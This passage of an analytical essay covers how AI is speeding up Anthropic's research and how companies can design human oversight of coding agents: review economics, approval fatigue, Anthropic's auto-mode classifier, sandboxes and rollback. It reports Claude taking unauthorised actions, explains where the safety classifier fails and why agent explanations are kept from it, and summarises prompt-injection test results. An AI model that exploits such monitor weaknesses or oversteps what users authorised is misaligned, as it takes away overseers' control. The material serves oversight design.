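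METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that share applies to the index, AI accounts for about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

Much less of the public assessment covers what people still do. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers told METR they see "signs of life". For now, AI mostly lets people try more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one researcher from METR's interviews as saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, which suggests that an additional researcher is still worth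 a lot.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't see what METR concluded about human decisions. In June, Anthropic had named two human bottlenecks: code review, and employees coming up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Machine review may since have eased the first, but it doesn't address the surplus of ideas.

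### How much faster the researchers work

To improve its models twice as fast, a company needs its researchers to work far more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster they must work in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better models come partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to grow about tenfold. In informal Slack polls,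 Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at about twelve times, though METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

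If both inputs grow by the same factor, nearly half of the gain comes from compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, while METR puts its share at 80%. Tadepalli's objection may be right, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.

Neither calculation separates choosing an experiment from running it, but the dispute matters for setting direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress has already doubled without running into a shortage of compute, but that one could still come later. If AI let researchers prepare ten times as many experiments and the company had computers for only twice as many, they would have to drop four out of five, so choosing well would matter more than it did when writing the code was the slow part.

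Anthropic and METR also disagreed about what the data meant. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, which both sides had, and people still had to decide whether to count that as two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

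### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers work with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work with and without checkable answers. On checkable tasks, mostly in software, the length of tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models can now finish tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

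The models did worse when the work required judgment. In one task they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The first result matters more here. A good test of an AI system has to measure something important that existing tests miss, so designing one is close to choosing a research problem. It would help to know how many human-designed tests METR's employees would have found useful, since researchers also discard many of their own ideas. Part of the gap could also come from missing information that a better briefing would supply, because METR's employees know which tests METR lacks and the models may not have. Models are also improving on tasks that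 are hard to score, though people remain ahead on these two.

OpenAI has found the same gap between checkable work and judgment in its own data, as Faisal also reports. This makes it less likely that the gap comes from how METR designed its tasks.

### Whether judgment is the next skill to be automated

In the more conservative of Anthropic's two readings of its evidence, Claude never learns to choose research problems well. People spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. If the share is 5%, one person could in principle direct twenty times as much work as before. The human role would last, but a company would need few people for it unless it took on much more work.

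Anthropic adds that brilliant ideas matter less than people tend to think. Major inventions in AI arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This seems right about the past, but someone still has to choose what to make bigger, and a wrong choice can tie up a lot of computing power.

In the other reading, judgment is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% on the detours supports this, and so does a newer measure, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the share for August 2026. It was under 1%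 in February, according to a Chinese-language report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models assessed how much of each kind of task Claude does.

Claude didn't do any of the measured work fully autonomously, and it can lead a task without having chosen it. The index is therefore better evidence of how people delegate work than of who decides what is worth doing. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast, extrapolated from the trend, that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. That is possible, but many different curves would fit half a year of growth.

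Judgment may improve more slowly than coding because of how models learn. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics largely by rewarding correct answers, which a machine can check within seconds or minutes. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that quickly, but smaller decisions have quick results. A company's session records show what a researcher tried and what happened next. Anthropic found its 129 detours this way, and developers could use such records to train a model to recognise a dead end. They have far fewer examples of large decisions, because a company might make only a few dozen a year and some take years to prove right or wrong.

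The parts of direction-setting will probably become automatable at different times. Knowing when to abandon an approach looks closest to automation. Deciding which results to trust partly involves repeating experiments and trying them in new settings, which agents can do when told to. Choosing the problem looks furthest away, and difficulty is only part of the reason. A company has to decide how to divide its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. A model with excellent judgment could predict the results of either choice, but the company would still have to decide what it wanted and answer for that decision. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

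People could also get worse at this while models get better. New employees at Anthropic typically start with tasks others have defined, then work out their own approach to a goal, and only later choose which problems to work on. Claude now does much of the work they used to learn from, and according to PyTorchKR, Anthropic reported a fall in junior hiring in October. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Someone in that position will find it hard to say which results to trust, however experienced they were at the start.

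## What a human step costs and when it pays

At $120 an hour, an engineer's 20-minute review of a change costs the company $40. The change also waits until the engineer gets to it, and a pipeline can't deliver changes faster than its slowest required step. The delay and the limit on throughput often cost the company more than the review itself.

### The limit on overall speed

Suppose a feature takes ten hours, five of them coding, and agents make the coding eight times as fast. The coding shrinks to about 38 minutes, but the other five hours remain, so the team finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could never be more than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

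S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

S is the overall speedup, p is the share of the original time spent on the faster step, and s is how many times faster that step has become. In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 8.

Coding may take up less than half of software work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35%, with the rest going to things like review, debugging, meetings and working out requirements. At that share, coding eight times as fast would make the whole process only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Dubach (2026) uses the same share to argue that even a large gain in coding speed improves the whole process only modestly.

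The law also explains how a minor human step can become the main one. Say review takes one of the ten hours, and agents do the other nine hours of work eight times as fast. The feature now takes just over two hours, and review accounts for nearly half of that, although the reviewer works as before.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but a team with agents might build three versions of a page instead of holding a meeting about which one to build. The law also models one feature at a time, whereas agents can work on dozens at once and send them all to the same reviewer.

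### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where W is the time in days, μ is the number of changes the reviewer can handle per day, and λ is the number that arrive per day.

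| Arrivals per day | Average time | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Changes wait even when the reviewer has time to spare overall, because they arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't save idle time for busy periods. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the reviewer has so little spare time that a backlog takes a long time to clear.

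Each change also delays the ones behind it. In this model, one more change adds μ / (μ − λ)² days of waiting in total, which is 2.5 days at 8 arrivals a day and 40 days at 9.5. The extra change itself waits only two of those 40 days. Taking a few unimportant changes out of the queue therefore shortens the wait for the others. If the company stops requiring review for a fifth of its 9.5 daily changes, the average time for the rest falls from two days to less than half a day.

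Some pipelines produce far more pull requests than one person can review. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes one that produces about two an hour, or around 50 a day, and also runs at weekends. If weekends were as busy as weekdays and each reviewer handled 10 pull requests per working day, the company would need at least eight people to review them all. Seven would have no slack, and the queue would still grow.

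Adding reviewers works best when any of them can review any change. With 16 changes a day and two reviewers sharing one queue, a change gets through review in under 0.3 days on average. If each reviewer understands only half of the code, the changes split into two queues and the average rises to half a day. The second case seems closer to reality. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in Chen and Stratton's data on software firms, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

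Review isn't always the bottleneck. Some work in the pipeline had stalled when it was nearly done, and Cate noticed this only while travelling and adding no new work. Finishing that work, and writing specifications for large features before splitting them into smaller parts, put the pipeline on track to double its output in November.

In practice, a review queue eventually stops growing because overloaded reviewers skim changes or merge them unread, which reduces the benefit that was supposed to justify the wait.

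### When a review pays for itself

A human review pays when

d × f × L > R + D

Here d is the chance that the change still has a defect when it reaches the reviewer, f is the chance that the reviewer finds the defect, L is the loss prevented by finding it, R is the cost of the reviewer's time, and D is the cost of the delay.

In a hypothetical example where d is 1%, f is 30% and L is $10,000, the review is worth $30 on average. That is less than the $40 that 20 minutes of an engineer's time costs, even before counting the delay. If L were $1 million, the same review would be worth $3,000.

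L is the difference in cost between finding the defect now and finding it later, so a company can also reduce L without review. If it releases a change to one in twenty customers first and can switch it off quickly, a $1 million defect might cost only $50,000. The review would then be worth $150.

The least certain number is f, which nobody seems to have measured, but the formula can still be useful. If d is 1% and f is between 10% and 60%, a $40 review breaks even when the possible loss is between about $6,700 and $40,000. Ignoring delay, a company can skip the review when the possible loss is clearly below that range and keep it when the loss is clearly above.

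The value of d depends partly on which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often projects reverted changes by five agents. The odds of a revert ranged from 0.50 times a shared baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times for the worst. If the baseline were 2%, projects would revert about 1% of the best agent's changes and 2.6% of the worst agent's. Some of this difference may come from the tasks people gave each agent, and projects also revert changes for reasons other than defects.

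Better machine checks lower d for every agent. The figures in the next table are again invented. In this example, new checks remove four out of five of the defects that used to reach the reviewer.

| Change | d | f | L | Value of review before | Value of review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page footer | 1% | 50% | $500 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Search box | 2% | 30% | $10,000 | $60 | $12 |
| Refund rules | 1% | 30% | $100,000 | $300 | $60 |
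| Customer login | 0.5% | 20% | $2 million | $2,000 | $400 |

At $40 per review, reading the footer change was never worth the cost. Reading the search change used to be worth it but no longer is, and the refund and login changes are still worth reading. The last column is probably too high, because the defects that machines miss tend to be harder for people to see too, which lowers f. Machine checks also cost money. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028.

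R should include the author's time as well as the reviewer's. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that at Google, authors actively spend about an hour on each change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $120 an hour, that raises the cost of a $40 review to $160. Most of the added cost disappears when an agent answers the comments, so an agent's change can be cheaper to review than a colleague's. However, an agent's change may need more than one review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that pull requests from GitHub's agent, Copilot, each take several human reviews.

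Delay can cost more than everything else. If holding a change back costs the company $50 a day, then at 8 arrivals a day an extra review costs $40 for reading and $125 for the 2.5 days of waiting it causes. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the waiting costs $2,000. Reviewing the refund rules, worth $300 in the table before the new checks, would pay at 8 arrivals a day but not at 9.5. The company would do better to hire another reviewer or take footer changes out of the queue than to stop reviewing the refund rules.

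The formula covers only the defects that reviewers catch. If the company also relies on review to keep the code tidy, teach colleagues or establish who is responsible for a change, it has to add the value of those benefits separately.

### Trials of developer speed

The Amdahl calculation also depends on how much faster AI makes a developer, which is hard to measure. METR first tried to measure it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

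The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after finishing they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and most of them had never used the study's code editor. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is the more lasting result. The researchers counted only the developers' own time, so they couldn't tell whether AI made more work for code reviewers.

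METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but in February 2026 it judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

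The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the trial found.

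A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), weakly supports this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If most of the missing tasks were of that kind, leaving them out lowered the average speedup.

Surveys give much higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some unimportant tasks very quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported the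 smallest gains in value.

### What eight times the code is worth

The same distinction matters for Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per engineer. In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more research this implies. The simplest version of the model is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

where Y is a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and writing, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, which is roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If C grows eightfold and O stays the same, output grows by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. With a coding share of 30%, it would grow about 1.9 times.

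Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for an eightfold speedup with the same share of one half. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how well code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without extra planning to match. At high values, code and planning can easily replace each other. The simple formula corresponds to σ = 1, where a researcher can partly make up for less planning by running more experiments.

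One might expect the result to depend heavily on σ, but it hardly does:

| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code can't replace much other work, researchers will spend less time coding and more on other work, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If code replaces other work easily, they will spend most of their day coding, so the same eightfold output takes a much smaller speedup. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where they cancel most exactly.

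At σ = 0, researchers who spend their time sensibly would never produce more than twice as much code, because they couldn't use the extra. So the eightfold figure means either that human work limits research less strictly than Amdahl's law suggests, or that much of the code has little value. Kwa discusses three ways the code could have little value.

One is verbosity. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83, eight times as many lines amount to only 4.4 times as much code, and output roughly doubles. Kwa replies that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in about half a year. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so verbosity could explain the rise only if newer models were far wordier than older ones.

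Another is barely useful code, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which nobody would have drawn by hand. A related version of the model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, gives 2.3 to 2.7.

The third is misallocated time. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, but they may write code because it has become more fun.

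The objections are more serious in combination. If half of the lines are padding and half of the remaining code is nearly worthless, eight times the code is effectively only twice as much, and output rises to only 1.4 times its earlier level. Kwa considers effects that large unlikely and settles on about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree. The model also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the output estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 times.

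Kwa guessed in July that Anthropic's overall pace of research would double once output per researcher reached about 3.5 times its old level, which could happen within a year or so. METR's November estimate suggests that the pace had already doubled, though not only because of AI.

### From more code to more finished software

At ordinary companies, much of the extra code is held up before it reaches users. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents increased commits, or saved changes, by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Releases are an imperfect measure, since a team can put more into each one, but the gap is large. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, attributes the gap to the human work that comes after coding, and adds that researchers expect AI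 to help with that work too as it improves.

Chen and Stratton have better data because they can follow work inside firms from the first lines of code to a finished task. They compare firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. The November figures come from Woodruff's account of their updated paper, which covers 655 firms.

| After a firm adopts agents | August version (data to March 2026) | November version (data to August 2026) |
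|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change; at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The increase in finished tasks may mean that firms are getting better at turning code into software, or that newer agents write code that needs less correction. Either way, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took nearly 60% longer. Firms responded by putting an estimated 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review.

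Woodruff had argued that most teams approve code unread when they have too much of it to review, but now says this was wrong about these firms. Reviewers left more comments, and bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly. Woodruff concludes that the review bottleneck is useful because reviewers catch bad code and send it back. That is plausible, but a queue also delays good code, and slower reviews may only mean that the code is harder to understand. Woodruff also admits that firms that pay for an analytics service may be unusually disciplined, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

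Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, much as Amdahl's law would suggest. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will try to achieve the larger increase by approving changes automatically, which would shorten approval times just as much as better reviewing would.

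Adding an AI reviewer doesn't seem to be enough to help people keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. Perhaps the most overloaded people were the most likely to try it, which would hide a benefit. Developers found it more useful when the company gave people time for review, when authors checked their changes more before submitting them, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

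Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, a code review vendor, paid for the survey.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same bottleneck throughout the economy. The cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person verify the result hardly falls, because it depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the value an economy gets from AI depends on how much checking that economy can do.

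They also expect companies to release unchecked work because others bear part of the loss. Suppose a defect would do $100,000 of damage, of which the company pays $10,000 and its customers the rest. With the earlier chances of 1% and 30%, a review is worth $300 in total but only $30 to the company. If the review costs $40, the company will skip it. If the company had to pay for all of the damage, it would choose to do the review without being ordered to.

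The theory is convincing about human reading but less convincing about verification in general, because the human time needed doesn't have to grow with the amount of code when a proof checker is used. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, but this warning applies much less to tests and proofs than to one model reviewing another.

Catalini and colleagues also predict that wages for any task a machine can measure will fall towards the cost of the computing needed to do it, however much training the task used to require. Pay would move to people who verify results, take on liability for them or do work that nobody can measure.

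Reviewers gain from cheaper coding only as long as review stays hard to automate. Suppose a finished change is worth $200 to a company, and coding it used to cost $150 and now costs $20. The amount left for review and profit has risen from $50 to $180. If nothing can ship without a certain engineer's review, that engineer can ask for a good part of it. If a machine can do an equally good review for $20, the company has little reason to pay a person more.

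Experts may even help to automate their own work, because writing down what they know creates the material that trains their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse." An engineer who turns each correction into a rule for the harness does much the same. The rules help the company and improve later changes, but they remove one reason to ask that engineer again.

Evidence from earlier AI is consistent with part of this account. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that demand for labour fell between 2010 and 2023 in the tasks most exposed to AI. Their model also accounts for whether the exposure is concentrated in a few of a job's tasks. This matters because an engineer can move from coding to specifications and review if AI takes over only the coding, but not if every task is exposed.

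So far, agents don't seem to have had a large effect on the number of jobs. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a moderate loss of engineering jobs would still fit their data.

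## Designing human oversight and assigning responsibility

A company that can't have people check everything has to choose what they will check, what to show them, how long to wait for an answer, and how to undo the result if the answer was wrong. These choices depend on each other. For example, a company can let an agent edit data fairly freely if it can restore yesterday's database in five minutes, but it should be much more careful if it has never tested its backups.

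### What triggers a human decision

The simplest rule is for the agent to ask a person before every action, which is roughly how Claude Code started out. With this rule, nobody has to work out in advance which actions are dangerous. But if an agent runs 300 commands a day and one of them is dangerous, yes is the right answer 299 times, and the person will probably say yes to the dangerous one too.

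A company can instead ask for human review only when a program or model rates a change as risky, as the Claude Code team does. Wang calls whether a person has read the code an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That seems right, but nobody looks at the changes wrongly rated as safe. A one-line edit to a settings file can look trivial but switch off the login check. Requiring human review for a fixed list of files catches some of these cases, because it doesn't depend on the risk rating.

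Letting the agent ask when it is unsure takes the least human time. This works for questions the agent detects it can't answer, such as which of two contradictory documents is current, but not for mistakes it hasn't detected, such as the wrong start date for refunds.

A random sample also covers the changes that everyone considered safe, so it can measure how well the other checks work. This is its main use, since a company that reads one merged change in fifty can catch at most about 2% of the faults. If 1% of the automatically merged changes contain a serious fault, a sample of 50 has only a 40% chance of including one, but a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. So if 300 randomly chosen changes contain no serious faults, the true share is probably below 1%.

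That calculation assumes that the reader finds every fault. A reader who finds only 30% of them would need about 1,000 clean changes to justify the same conclusion. A company can measure how often its own reviewers find faults by planting some, much as airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An agent could add a known fault to an occasional change, and the pipeline would block that change whatever the reviewer decided. The rate at which reviewers find faults is also the least certain number in the break-even formula for human review.

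### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. In the company's figures from August 2026, they accepted 97%. These high rates don't prove that people are careless, because a careful person would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 89% of the same commands.

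The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer protecting a real customer database would probably do better. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reaches the later prompts, because people who click without reading get there sooner. Anthropic also ran the study while deciding whether to make the classifier the default. Even so, these distortions would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 points.

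Many users had already stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which permits almost anything, since the agent can write a Python program that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automatic check, these users would realistically have no check.

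### Sandboxes and automatic approval

A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent can act freely because it can't reach anything valuable. The shop's agent could build the whole refund button in a sandbox, with a test payment system and fake cards. The protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention or on the agent's judgment. But somebody has to set up each new tool the agent needs, and work that requires the internet or a live system breaks the isolation.

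Anthropic's *auto mode*, which became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, is meant for work that doesn't fit in a sandbox. It treats actions differently depending on what they can damage:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without a check, because they change nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets people review and undo them.
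3. The classifier judges everything else, including most commands and anything sent over the internet.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the actions that the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' ordinary work, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent with 300 checked actions a day would be needlessly interrupted about 25 times with the filter alone and about once with both stages.

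The second stage also increases the share of dangerous actions that get through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude did, or tried to do, something the user hadn't authorised, whereas the filter alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Better knowledge of programming wouldn't settle this, because the question is what the user wanted.

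Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. The explanations could persuade the classifier that an action was fine because "the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the results could include instructions that an attacker had planted in a file. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier was worse at catching unauthorised actions.

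If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This wasn't an experiment, however, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

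OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in content such as web pages and files. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is an imperfect comparison of the two classifiers, because the newest Claude models resisted over 99.9% of the attacks without one. Auto-review seems to have made more of a difference. Without it, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

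Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if reviewers don't have to go through fifty trivial requests before they reach the important one.

### What the person sees and how long they have

Suppose an agent needs approval to run a command that deletes "old" refund records. An engineer who sees only the command has to work out which records it would affect. A more useful request would read, "This permanently deletes 48,200 records, including 310 from this month. A backup was last restored successfully on 3 November." The engineer can then see that something is wrong without understanding the command.

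The database should supply those numbers, because the agent may have misunderstood which records are old. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier. People might benefit from a milder version, in which they see the action and its measured effects before the agent's reasons.

Anthropic's training material recommends ranking the machine reviewers' findings on a finished pull request by severity, so that the person can concentrate on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, would ask for a decision earlier, when the engineer can read a plan of two hundred lines instead of two thousand lines of code. An objection at that point also takes less work to address, because there is nothing to rebuild.

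People who review agents' requests need enough time to check them and refuse if necessary. Someone who gets 60 requests an hour has a minute for each, which is too short to check a database. A company can limit how many requests reach each person, so that a sudden rush delays the agents instead of making the decisions worse.

A team also has to decide what an agent should do if nobody answers its request for approval. Refusal is the sensible default for anything permanent. If the change is small and easy to undo, the agent could reasonably go ahead after an hour. Waiting can also be dangerous. If a refund button starts paying twice at midnight and the agent waits until morning for permission to switch it off, the company will lose money all night. Agents should probably be free to take actions that stop harm and are easy to reverse, such as switching off a feature, even when they would need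 approval to switch it on.

### Staged release and rollback

Programmers can usually undo a code change by rolling back to the previous version. They can also put a new feature behind a switch and turn it off without replacing the program. But rollback doesn't undo what the code has already done. For example, if a faulty refund button has been paying customers twice, rolling back stops further double payments but doesn't recover the money already paid out.

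A delay can make such actions reversible. The shop could hold each refund for a day to give a bookkeeping program time to find duplicates before the money leaves its account. It could also mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, but the shop could let an agent change the refund code with much less supervision.

Staged release, in which a few customers get a change first, limits the damage from common faults but often misses rare ones. If a shop has 1,000 orders a day and gives the new version to one customer in twenty, that version handles about 50 orders a day. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 will show up about once every 20 days. A company that extends the release to everyone after two days without problems has learned very little about whether the new version has such a fault.

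### An example policy for three changes

Osmani recommends letting agents work unattended where a check takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fool. People should stay involved where mistakes are serious and only a person can catch them. Osmani gives logins, billing and public interfaces as examples.

| | Text correction | Database migration | Login system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Fix a spelling mistake on the delivery page | Store refunds as whole cents instead of decimal fractions | Let customers log in with a code sent by email |
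| When a person decides | After the merge, for a random one in fifty | Before the agent deletes the old data | Before coding, before the merge and before full release |
| What the person sees | The old and new sentences | Mismatched amounts, the state of the backup, what becomes impossible afterwards | The plan, the code and the machine reviewers' findings |
| If nobody answers | The correction stays | The old data stays | The change waits |
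| Undoing it | Minutes | Easy until the deletion | Easy for the code, impossible for stolen data |
| Who answers for it | Whoever runs the website | The engineer who approves the deletion | The engineer in charge of logins |

Even the text correction needs one exception. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" on the refund page alters one character but commits the company to a longer refund period for every customer. An automatic rule should therefore send any change to a number, a price or the terms of sale to the head of support. The rule can work by detecting changed digits, without interpreting the text.

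The migration looks like one dangerous operation, but an engineer can split it so that only the last step is permanent:

1. Add an empty field for cents next to the old amount.
2. Record every new refund in both fields.
3. Copy the old refunds into the new field and compare each pair.
4. Make the program use the new field, but keep filling in the old one.
5. A month later, delete the old field.

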